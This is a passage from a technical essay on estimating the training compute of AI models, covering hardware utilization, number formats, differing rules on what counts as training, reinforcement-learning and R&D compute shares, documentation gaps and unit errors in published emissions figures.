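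Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts all the operations the chips perform, including some the model does not strictly require. Most of these extra operations come from recomputing activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. Storing all the activations can take more memory than the chips have, so developers can discard most of them and repeat parts of the forward pass when the backward pass needs them.

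Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter to the usual six, or 33%. The repeated operations don't train the model any further, so they count towards HFU but not MFU. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) proposes repeating only the part of attention that uses a lot of memory but little arithmetic. For a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), this adds only 2.7% to the number of operations.

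The paper's timings for that model show how far apart the two measures can be:

| Method | Time per training step | MFU | HFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the whole forward pass | 18.13 seconds | 39% | about 52% |
| Repeating part of attention | 13.75 seconds | 51.4% | 52.8% |

The paper gives the utilization figures in the second row, and those in the first row follow from the longer time and the extra 33% of operations. The chips were about equally busy in both cases, but with full recomputation a quarter of their work repeated earlier calculations. If a developer reported the 52% simply as "utilization", an outsider who put it into the hardware formula would get an estimate 33% too high.

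### What utilization to assume

In 2022, Epoch AI recommended assuming 30% utilization for large language models and 40% for other networks. Its evidence included its own tests of image networks on single chips (30–75%) and published figures of 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Epoch AI's current documentation gives a range of 30–50%. Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20–60%, but they take it from 2022 work led by Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, who is also one of their co-authors. The three recommendations therefore should not count as independent evidence.

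If an estimator assumes 40% utilization and the true figure is between 30% and 50%, the compute estimate will be at most 33% too high or 20% too low. If true utilization can be from 20% to 60%, the estimate could be twice the actual compute or a third too low.

Recent technical reports can be used to check these ranges. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) gives a figure for a mixture-of-experts model trained on about 6,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) quotes Meta's figures for Llama 3.1. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five Romanian language models that took a total of 9.06 × 10²¹ FLOP and 5,682 H100-hours. The average utilization is easy to calculate from these totals.

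| Model | Chips | Utilization in pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Neurograf v1 | 4 H100s | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 39% or 44%, depending on how attention is counted |
| Llama 3.1 | H100s | 38–43% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | about 6,000 Ascend chips | 30% |
| EngGPT2 | A100s | 21% |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300s | 21% in steady operation, 18% on average |

Four of the six utilization rates are within Epoch AI's current range, though one is at its lower end. For the other two, assuming 40% utilization would cause a large error. EngGPT2's pre-training took 235,000 A100-hours, which at 40% gives 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice the paper's figure of 5.5 × 10²². The higher estimate would also put the model above the European Commission's 10²³ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models.

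The error for Beam would be larger because of the time lost to interruptions. Assuming 40% utilization for the full 21.9 days gives 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training, which is 3.1 times the parameter-token estimate and just over the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Epoch AI's documentation says that an estimate based on an assumed utilization should still qualify for its "Confident" label, which allows a factor of 3. The estimate for Beam would fall just outside that margin, even though Reflection published the exact number of chips and the length of the run. Epoch AI would avoid this error by using the parameter-token formula.

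Low utilization has several causes. A mixture-of-experts model must load many experts' parameters from memory, and each expert processes only some of the tokens. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains that such a model can therefore need more memory traffic than a dense model for the same number of operations. According to Epoch AI's guide, memory has not sped up as fast as processors, so chips spend more time waiting for data. This may partly explain Beam's low figure on very new chips.

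Utilization also depends on the shape of a calculation. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, timed layers of image networks on an Nvidia RTX 4090, varying their dimensions while keeping the number of operations the same. The times differed greatly, because a chip can do some calculations in parallel more easily than others. The times also jumped and oscillated as the dimensions changed, and a formula fitted to predict them generally underestimated them. In the Neurograf project, utilization was low for the smallest model, highest in the middle of the model family and lower again for the largest.

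Later training stages often have even lower utilization. For EngGPT2, it fell to 14% in the long-context stage and about 8% in a stage called mid-training. For Beam, it was 13.7% when training on contexts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000. Some of Beam's decline may come from the way Reflection counts operations, which leaves out the part of attention that grows with context length. That part was only about 2% of all operations in pre-training but is likely to be much more at 512,000 tokens. These later stages are usually short, so assuming they had the same utilization as pre-training has little effect on the estimate of total compute. For EngGPT2, it would add about 4%.

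### DeepSeek-V3 and the choice of peak speed

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of how the number format affects an estimate, because DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit numbers and published the inputs to both formulas. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the parameter-token formula gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The H800 is a variant of the H100 with slower links between chips, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* mentions no reduction in its 8-bit or 16-bit speed. An outsider can therefore use the H100's peaks. In 2.664 million hours, the chips could have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the dense 16-bit peak and twice as much at the 8-bit peak. Dividing the parameter-token estimate by these totals gives the implied utilization. The table also shows what an outsider who had only the chip-hours would get by assuming 40%:

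| Peak speed used | FLOP per second | Implied utilization | Estimate at 40% (FLOP) | Ratio to 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 989 trillion | 35% | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 trillion | 17% | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 trillion | 9% | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 |

Developers usually measure utilization against a chip's 16-bit peak, so the typical range of 30–50% does not apply to the 8-bit peak. Combining that range with the 8-bit peak for an 8-bit run more than doubles the estimate, and using the sparse 8-bit figure by mistake would put DeepSeek-V3 above the AI Act's threshold. The 16-bit and 8-bit peaks both give the right answer if utilization is measured against that same peak.

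DeepSeek uses the 16-bit peak. It measured utilization at 38.9% when counting only the token pairs that attention needs, and 43.7% when counting all pairs. Both are higher than the 35% in the table because they include attention. At DeepSeek's measured speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day, 38.9% utilization corresponds to about 2.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 6.7 FLOP per active parameter per token. At that rate, pre-training took 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the outsider's estimate, which assumed 40% of the 16-bit peak, would be only 3% too high.

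When chips work in several number formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the smallest format, and they accept that this may overestimate total compute. That may suit a regulator who would rather check too many models than miss one. In a dataset, it would make the estimates worse, because models trained in 8-bit would appear to have used about twice as much compute as they did, relative to those trained in 16-bit.

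The 16-bit peak works better because training in 8-bit numbers is much less than twice as fast as training in 16-bit. Developers keep some of the calculation in 16-bit to protect accuracy. Nvidia, for example, trained Nemotron-H with 8-bit numbers in most layers but 16-bit in the first four and last four (*Nemotron-H*, 2025). Converting numbers between formats also takes time.

*Puro-2B* (2026) reports that 8-bit operations made up 72% of the computation in training a small language model. If those operations ran twice as fast and nothing else changed, training would be 1.56 times as fast, but the measured speedup was 1.36. In *LLMQ* (2025), which tested training on consumer chips, 91% of the operations for a 7-billion-parameter model were in 8-bit. The same calculation gives a limit of 1.83, but the speedup reached only about 1.5 for sufficiently large models.

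The gap between peak and actual speed is wider for 4-bit training, which developers have begun to use for large models such as *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the 4-bit peak is at least four times the 16-bit peak, but *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) found that training in 4-bit was only about 20% faster overall than in 16-bit. If the model would have reached 40% utilization in 16-bit, applying 40% to the 4-bit peak would give an estimate at least 3.3 times too high. The developers also switched to 16-bit after about 4.5 trillion of the planned 6 trillion tokens, so no single peak applies to the whole run.

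A published utilization gives the correct number of operations only when multiplied by the same peak the developer used to calculate it. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* uses the 16-bit peak for all its runs, including those in 8-bit, so that readers can compare them. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* also uses the 16-bit peak for its 4-bit runs and notes that utilization can then exceed 100%. Even a figure above 100% gives the correct number of operations when multiplied by the 16-bit peak, but multiplying it by the 4-bit peak gives at least four times the correct number.

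## Which computation counts as training

Two estimators can agree on every parameter count, token count and chip-hour and still get different totals, because they count different computations as training. Most of the calculations so far were for pre-training, the main training run. Several shorter stages follow, together called post-training. Developers also run computations that improve the finished model without directly changing its parameters.

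### Work other than pre-training

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from its own scored answers. A simple program can score some of these, such as solutions to maths problems. For others, the developer may use a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. Reward models are auxiliary models, which help to train another model but are not part of the finished product.

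Synthetic data is training material that a model generated. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher, usually a larger model. The teacher can generate text or supply soft labels, which are its probabilities for every possible next token. Developers also merge models by averaging their parameters. They run many experiments and abandon some runs partway.

Some computation could be counted toward more than one model. For example, DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability from its R1 series of models during DeepSeek-V3's brief post-training, but the chip-hours in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* exclude R1's training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 started from V3's pre-trained base model and that its training reused some of V3's fine-tuning data. An estimator has to decide whether to count V3's pre-training toward R1's total, and whether to count any of the work on R1 toward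 V3's.

### Three written rules

Epoch AI gives each model in its database a figure for total training compute, which includes the compute used to train any pre-trained base model it has as a component. It records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. Epoch AI counts training as fine-tuning if the developers call it that, or if they clearly took a pre-trained model and trained it further in a distinct phase. The same work could therefore be recorded in different columns if two developers describe it differently.

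The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For ordinary general-purpose models, it counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. To assess whether a model passes the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold, it counts "cumulative" compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes compute used to train distillation teachers and reward models, and compute for experiments that helped only by informing the developer's staff.

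Erben and colleagues proposed a third rule in their study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC). They count computation that updates the final model's parameters and "model-dependent" processes, which produce training signals tailored to the model's current state. Reinforcement learning is an example, because the model generates the answers as it learns. They leave out the computation used to generate synthetic data that could be reused to train other models.

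The table uses the Commission's cumulative definition. "Not stated" means that Epoch AI's methods page has no rule for that kind of work.

| Work | Epoch AI | Commission | JRC study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, including an earlier base model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Separate column | Yes | Yes |
| Generating answers during RL | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Generating reusable synthetic text | Not stated | Yes, unless public | No |
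| Running a teacher to get soft labels | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Training the teacher | Not stated | No | No |
| Training a reward model | Not stated | No | Usually no |
| Merging models trained on different data | Base models only | All of their training | Shared base once, plus each model's further training |
| Discarded runs and experiments | Not stated | No | No |

Some of the Commission's entries follow from its general rule. For example, its annex does not mention RL by name, but answers a model generates privately for its own training are non-public synthetic data.

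Erben and colleagues exclude reusable synthetic text because it resembles human-written text, whose production nobody counts. They add that an auditor could hardly tell which model wrote it, and that a developer who generates data should not face a higher count than one who buys it. They acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act poses a difficulty for this position, since it lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

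Their rule counts a teacher model's computation when it supplies soft labels but not when it writes text, although the arithmetic per token is about the same. Under the Commission's rule, a developer can lower a model's counted training compute by publishing the synthetic data, even though the model and the work stay the same.

Counting rules differ most for models assembled from other models. Erben and colleagues give the example of a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They recommend counting only the largest component, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission counts the training of all the weights that go into a model, which gives 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues concede that their approach could let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they know of no evidence that this is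 common.

### One model under all three rules

Suppose a developer pre-trains the hypothetical 10-billion-parameter model from the first section on 2 trillion tokens. A 100-billion-parameter teacher model then generates 500 billion tokens of text, which the developer keeps private. The developer fine-tunes the new model on the best 100 billion tokens of that text. In the RL stage, the new model generates 1 trillion tokens of answers, an existing 10-billion-parameter reward model scores them all, and the new model trains on the best quarter.

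Scoring a token takes about two operations per parameter, the same as generating it. The figures below are in units of 10²² FLOP and exclude attention.

| Work | Compute | Epoch AI, main column | Commission | JRC study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Teacher writes text | 10 | – | 10 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| RL: generating answers | 2 | – | 2 | 2 |
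| RL: scoring answers | 2 | – | 2 | 2 |
| RL: training on answers | 1.5 | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **28.1** | **12** | **28.1** | **18.1** |

The totals range from 1.2 × 10²³ to 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a factor of 2.3, even though none of them contains a guessed input or a mistake. A poor choice of c would cause a smaller difference for most language models. Epoch AI's figure would rise to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP if its fine-tuning column were added, or to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP if that column also included the compute used to generate and score the answers.

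Publishing the teacher's text would lower the Commission's figure to 1.8 × 10²³, the same as the JRC study's. Erben and colleagues would also let a developer skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, which could bring their figure as low as about 1.5 × 10²³.

None of these totals includes the teacher's own training. If the teacher trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fifty times as much as the new model's pre-training. Leaving it out makes sense because one teacher can serve many students and would otherwise be counted in every student's total. But then much of a small model's ability can come from computation that no rule counts as part of its training.

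### Why reinforcement learning makes scope matter more

Pre-training mostly uses existing text, whereas RL also requires compute to generate text and score it. The constant of 8 mentioned earlier covers generation only if the model trains on every token it generates. The invented model trains on a quarter of the tokens it generates, and a reward model processes all of them. The RL stage therefore takes 22 operations per parameter for each token used in training, and an estimator who multiplied those tokens by 6 operations per parameter would count only 27% of the stage's compute.

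Different training methods divide their compute differently. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), a study of RL for robot-learning systems, counts answer generation, parameter updates and reward evaluation separately, and notes that some methods use most of their compute to run the reward model. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which learned by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search for each move took 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and the training on that move took 10¹¹ FLOP, so counting only the training would miss 99.8% of the total.

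The hardware formula includes all of this work automatically, but RL uses chips inefficiently. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the development of Olmo 3. In RL for the "Think" variant, which reasons at length before it answers, the chips that updated the parameters were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for answers to be generated. Generating the answers used 87% of the energy of that variant's own post-training.

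Their figures allow a comparison of the two formulas. The 32-billion-parameter Think model used 96,561 H100-hours for RL and a short stage of preference tuning, in which it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. At the H100's 16-bit peak and an assumed utilization of 40%, that is 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. But the model trained on only about 18.7 billion tokens in RL, which at 8 operations per parameter per token comes to 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, almost thirty times less.

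The lower figure leaves out preference tuning and any answers the team generated but did not use, so the true total is somewhat higher. The figure implies a utilization of only about 1.4%, so applying a typical pre-training utilization to RL would greatly overstate the compute. Ignoring RL altogether would miss 8% of the final model's chip-hours.

### How large is the share of reinforcement learning?

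Few developers publish the share of training compute that went to post-training, and those that do measure different things. *EngGPT2* reports the share in both chip-hours and FLOP, and the chip-hour share is more than twice the FLOP share because utilization was below 10%. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding-tool company Cursor disclosed that it used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the base model.

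| Model | Work included | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | All post-training | 0.2% of chip-hours |
| EngGPT2 | All post-training | 1.6% of chip-hours, about 0.6% of FLOP |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Preference tuning and RL | 8% of chip-hours |
| Composer 1.5 | RL | Over 50% of compute |

The Olmo 3 figure is the best documented of the high ones, but it was soon out of date. *Olmo 3* reports that after the first release, the team continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. This extra training used about 113,000 chip-hours, more than all the preference tuning and RL that Morrison and colleagues recorded for the first version. If their figure excludes it, the share for the newer model is about 16%.

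The evidence for Composer 1.5 is second-hand, and one coding model is not enough to support Digital Applied's broader claim that post-training now exceeds pre-training at the leading companies. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says that RL was a small fraction of total training cost in the early days of o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models, and that public data on RL scaling is thin. For most closed models, an outsider cannot rule out an RL share of training as low as a few percent or as high as half.

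Leaving out RL hardly matters if it makes up 10% of training compute, because the estimate may be off by a factor of 3 anyway, but it halves the estimate if RL makes up 50%. Leaving it out would also distort comparisons between years if newer models used more RL than older ones. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that different kinds of training bring different gains in capability for the same compute, so totals that include RL aren't fully comparable either.

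Synthetic data can be an even larger omission. The Olmo 3 team used about 4.9 million chip-hours on a supercomputer to generate training data and filter RL prompts. Those chips were slower than H100s, so the hours are not comparable to H100-hours, but Morrison and colleagues estimate that this work emitted 675 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, compared with 647 tonnes for all the final training runs combined.

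### Final runs and research compute

All three rules are meant to measure what went into one model. A company's research and development (R&D) compute is much larger, since it includes experiments, failed runs and unreleased models. For Olmo 3, development of this kind took 82% of 8.34 million chip-hours, not counting data generation. For each hour of final RL training, the team spent at least ten on RL runs that did not end up in a released model.

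Epoch AI found a similar pattern at OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, extended the analysis to two Chinese companies that had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
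|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending totals for the Chinese companies come from their accounts, but the costs of their final runs are estimates. Denain and Wu took most of the FLOP figures from Epoch AI's database and converted them into dollars using assumed utilization and chip prices. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

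RL adds further uncertainty, because Denain and Wu put its utilization at 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. The Olmo 3 calculation above fits the appendix's range better. Using that range would raise the estimated cost of each RL run, and so the share of spending that goes to final runs.

These are shares of spending, and final runs' shares of FLOP are probably higher. Research tends to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so a dollar spent on it buys fewer operations. If final runs take 10% of spending at 40% utilization, and research takes the other 90% at 20%, final runs account for 18% of the FLOP. Lower utilization in research would therefore make the gap between research and final runs narrower in operations than in spending, although Morrison and colleagues conclude that counting operations would widen it.

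### Adding up released models

Adding up the entries for a company's released models doesn't give its total compute. The sum leaves out research, which is usually the larger part, and any model without a published or estimated figure. It can also count the same computation more than once. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o. Under Epoch AI's rule, the total for each of these models includes GPT-4o's pre-training, so the sum would count that pre-training several times.

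Suppose a company pre-trains a base model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and makes three products from it, each with another 10²⁵ FLOP of RL. The final runs took 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Three database entries that each include the base model add up to at least 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which overestimates the final runs by at least 70%. But if the final runs were 10% of the company's R&D compute, the R&D total is 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a sum of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is only about a sixth of that. Denain and Wu avoid the overestimate by counting each base model once.

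The share of compute that estimates miss by leaving out development may also change over time. In an earlier project that focused on pre-training, Morrison and others found that development took about half of all compute, compared with 82% for Olmo 3. The ratio of total compute to final-run compute therefore rose from about two to more than five, an increase that a sum over released models would not capture.

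"Training" can have a broader meaning in company accounts, so the accounts alone don't settle which computation counts. The press reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, and Epoch AI treats the whole amount as R&D compute. The number of chips a company uses is a better starting point for estimating its total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of this kind for five leading developers, covering research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

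## Missing information and how it is filled in

An estimator who has chosen a formula and decided what counts as training still needs the inputs, and few developers publish them all. Wang and colleagues searched the model cards, configuration files and linked papers of the 5,227 open models in their carbon study and counted how many came with each detail:

| Detail | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
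| Type of GPU | 955 | 18.25% |
| Number of chips | 414 | 7.91% |
| Training time | 179 | 3.42% |
| Type of TPU system | 159 | 3.04% |
| Training location | 54 | 1.03% |
| Electricity used | 15 | 0.29% |

The hardware formula needs the type of chip, the number of chips and the training time. Only 179 models come with a training time, so all three are available for at most 3.4% of the models. The real share is probably lower, because some of the 179 may lack a chip type or count. Utilization is not on the list.

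The parameter-token formula is easier to use with open models. An open model's configuration file lists the number and width of its layers, and anyone can calculate the parameter count from those. The file doesn't give the number of training tokens, so that has to come from a model card or a paper.

Leading developers disclose little about their largest models. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It rated its estimates high-precision for nine, low-precision for 14 and speculative for ten. Only one figure, for Inflection-2, came directly from the developer. For eight of the speculative entries, Epoch AI gave no number and said only that training compute was probably above 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made 19 of the 33 models, and none of those 19 had a high-precision estimate.

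### Misread documents

A published number can still lead to a wrong estimate if the reader mistakes its unit. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, or about 1,300 hours of clock time. Mistaking the 1,300 hours for chip-hours would make the estimate 2,048 times too low. If the reader instead took the 2.664 million for clock hours and multiplied by the number of chips again, the estimate would be 2,048 times too high, but this error is easy to catch because it implies that the run lasted 304 years. Mistakes are harder to catch on a small run. If a model card lists "400 hours" and eight chips, the run may have lasted 17 days if those are clock hours or two days if they are chip-hours, and both are plausible.

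Mistaking total parameters for active ones, or the size of a dataset for the number of tokens processed, can also make an estimate wrong by a factor of 30 or more, as earlier examples showed.

When a developer gives no token count, Wang and colleagues reconstruct it from the settings of the training program:

**Training tokens ≈ steps × chips × accumulation × sequences per chip × tokens per sequence**

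Accumulation is the number of small batches each chip processes before the program adjusts the parameters. Suppose a developer trained for 100,000 steps on 64 chips, with an accumulation of 2 and eight sequences of 2,048 tokens in each small batch. The training run would process 2.1 × 10¹¹ tokens. But many developers state the batch size for the whole cluster, which here would be 1,024 sequences. An estimator who mistook 1,024 for the number per chip would count the chips and the accumulation twice and get 128 times too many tokens.

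Duplicates can make a total wrong even when each entry is correct. Wang and colleagues began with 6,638 repositories and removed 1,411, about a fifth. They dropped copies that other users had uploaded and versions compressed to run on smaller machines, because neither involved new training. Their emissions total probably excludes these duplicates, although their table of models by quality of documentation still adds up to 6,638. Dividing the reported emissions of each group of models by the group's average gives about 5,200 models in total, close to the number left after the removals.

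A figure for a family of models can also be mistaken for a figure for one of them. The disclosed emissions for Meta's CodeLlama series, 65 tonnes, cover all nine variants. If a program found that figure in each of the nine repositories and added them up, it would get 585 tonnes.

### Implausible figures and wrong units

Some published figures are wrong. Wang and colleagues found 338 models with disclosed emissions and rejected 46 of them, about one in seven, because the figures contained clear errors or failed a plausibility check.

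One of the rejected figures was for Cosmos-Reason1-7B, an Nvidia model with 7 billion parameters. Its documentation gave emissions of 5,380 tonnes and training compute of 3.26 × 10²¹ FLOP. Wang and colleagues compared this with GPT-3, for which they cite 552 tonnes and 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. By these figures, training the Nvidia model would have emitted almost ten times as much as training GPT-3 with about a hundredth of the compute, or roughly 940 times as much per operation.

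A factor so close to 1,000 suggests that someone confused kilograms with tonnes. With 5.38 tonnes, the emissions per operation would be within 10% of GPT-3's. An error in the FLOP figure is less likely, because at GPT-3's rate, 5,380 tonnes would correspond to 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model of this size would need 73 trillion training tokens to reach that. The figure has since disappeared from the model's repository.

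The error for KoalaAI/Text-Moderation, a small text classifier, was in the opposite direction. Its repository reported emissions of 0.04 grams. Wang and colleagues assumed 0.4 kilograms of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, so 0.04 grams corresponds to 0.0001 kilowatt-hours, enough to run an A100 for about one second. That is too little time to train the model. If the developer meant 0.04 kilograms, the same calculation gives 15 minutes, which is believable for fine-tuning a small classifier.

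Wang and colleagues seem to have made a unit error of their own. They report average emissions per unit of compute, which they propose as a standard measure of how cleanly developers train their models. For language models the average is 0.13 tonnes per EFLOP, and an EFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOP. Their figures for Llama 3.1 405B allow a check:

- 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 3.8 × 10⁷ EFLOP.
- The disclosed emissions are 8,930 tonnes, or 0.00023 tonnes per EFLOP.
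- At 0.13 tonnes per EFLOP, the model would have emitted 4.9 million tonnes, about 80 times the study's total for all 5,227 models.

The reported average for emissions per operation is about 550 times the value for Llama. Small models emit more per operation, but not by enough to explain the gap. In the study's fitted formula, emissions per operation fall by only about a third with each tenfold increase in compute, so a factor of 550 would require about sixteen tenfold increases.

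The numbers make sense if the unit is 10²¹ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B then comes to 0.23 tonnes per unit. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and emitted 154,000 tonnes, or 0.31 tonnes per unit. The mistake seems to affect only the label, since the study's estimate for Llama, 8,176 tonnes, is close to the disclosed figure. But using the printed unit to convert emissions into compute would give a result about a thousand times too low.

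### Language models as readers

Reading thousands of model cards by hand would cost too much, so Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for much of the work. It matched the many spellings of chip names to standard types, inferred from context whether hours were clock hours or chip-hours, and searched the web for technical reports. It also flagged unclear cases, such as extreme FLOP values, for people to inspect.

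Five people then independently checked a sample of the repositories. Wang and colleagues calculated how often these reviewers agreed and used the result to decide when to trust GPT-4o. They did not publish the agreement rate or GPT-4o's error rate, so readers can't tell how many misread entries remain.

Epoch AI's 4% error rate for number formats is the closest available measure of how often missing details are filled in incorrectly. That is about eight mistakes in 192 models, and with so few mistakes the true rate could be from about 2% to 8%. The effect of choosing the wrong number format is also fairly limited, usually changing the estimate by a factor of 2 or 4.

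Misread hours can cause much larger errors, especially when they make an estimate too high. Suppose all the models in a dataset used the same amount of compute, and a program makes 1% of the estimates 2,048 times too high. The total is then more than 21 times too high. If the same 1% were 2,048 times too low, the total would fall by only about 1%. Checking the largest entries by hand therefore protects a total far better than checking a random sample.

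### Three tiers of documentation

Wang and colleagues sorted the models into three tiers by how much information they could find. In Tier 1, the documents give the type of hardware, the chip-hours or the total FLOP in enough detail for a direct calculation. In Tier 2, the training compute is known or can be calculated, but details of the hardware or the training time are missing. In Tier 3, the documents give at most a parameter count.

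For Tier 2, they fitted a formula to models with better documentation. Using natural logarithms, with emissions in tonnes and the grid's carbon intensity in tonnes per megawatt-hour, the formula for models trained on A100s is:

**log(emissions) = −39.252 + 0.829 × log(FLOP) + 0.847 × log(carbon intensity)**

For H100s, the researchers subtract 0.827 from the natural logarithm of the result, which lowers the result by 56%. If they know that a developer used GPUs but not which type, they assume A100s. If they don't know the location either, they use the world average carbon intensity of 0.445 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

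For Tier 3, they fitted a formula that replaces compute with the parameter count:

**log(emissions) = −32.127 + 1.451 × log(parameters) + 0.343 × log(carbon intensity)**

They subtract about 1 for models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Models without even a parameter count get the average emissions of comparable models.

The invented model from the first section shows how much depends on the tier. It has 10 billion parameters and took 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, on 500 chips that ran for seven days. If the chips were H100s in servers of eight, on an average grid, Wang and colleagues' methods give these results:

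| What the developer disclosed | Estimated emissions |
|---|---|
| 84,000 H100-hours | 34 tonnes |
| FLOP and use of H100s | 27 tonnes |
| FLOP only | 61 tonnes |
| Parameter count only | 2.7 tonnes |

The first three estimates differ by a factor of 2.3, mainly because of the A100 assumption. The last is about a twelfth of the first. The parameter formula does not include training tokens, so it in effect uses the number typical of the models it was fitted to. For a model of this size, that is roughly 50 billion tokens instead of 2 trillion. The invented model's 200 tokens per parameter is not unusual today, as DeepSeek-V3 had 400 per active parameter.

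About half of the repositories are in Tier 3, but Wang and colleagues attribute only 7% of emissions to them. They calculated that 7% largely with the weak parameter formula, so it is not good evidence that the formula's errors have little effect on the total. If the Tier 3 estimates were ten times too low, correcting them would raise the study's total by 63%.

### Prototypes and averages

Wang and colleagues also fill gaps in the compute figures. When an image model's configuration file is incomplete, they take the missing values from a "prototype", a well-known model of the same kind. For Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of square patches, the prototype is a Google model that takes images 224 pixels wide and divides them into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It processes 197 tokens per image, one for each of the 196 patches and one for the image as a whole. If the undocumented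 model took images 384 pixels wide and used the same patch size, it would process 577 tokens per image, and the estimate would be about a third of the correct figure.

For convolutional networks, an older design for images, some researchers run the downloaded model on random input and count the operations. This way they don't have to guess at the layers, but they use the same image size for every model and still need to know how many images the developer trained on.

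When a model's FLOP can't be calculated at all, it is assigned the average of all other models in its category. This average is a poor guess for any one model, because a few very large models dominate it. If nine models used 10²⁰ FLOP each and a tenth used 10²³, the average would be about 10²², which is 100 times too high for the nine and ten times too low for the tenth. The total would still be correct if undocumented models were on average as large as documented ones. But they may well be smaller, since companies that can pay for large training runs can also pay for a technical report, and in that case the total is too high.

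### Estimates from benchmark scores

Developers who keep their parameters, data and hardware secret still publish their models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so Epoch AI works backwards from the scores to the compute. The procedure has several steps:

1. Collect benchmark scores for many models, including some whose training compute is known.
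2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates the score to the training compute.
3. Find the point on each curve where the score matches that of the undisclosed model, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of the results from all the benchmarks.
5. Test the method by leaving out a model with known compute and estimating it from the others.
6. Combine the result with any evidence about the developer's hardware.

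The third step depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose models score 50% on a benchmark with 10²⁴ FLOP, 82% with 10²⁵ and 95% with 10²⁶. An increase from 80% to 82% raises the compute estimate by about a fifth, while an increase from 95% to 97%, where the curve is flatter, more than doubles it. Changes in the wording of the prompts can easily shift a score by two percentage points, so a score on a benchmark that models have nearly solved is weak evidence of how much compute was used.

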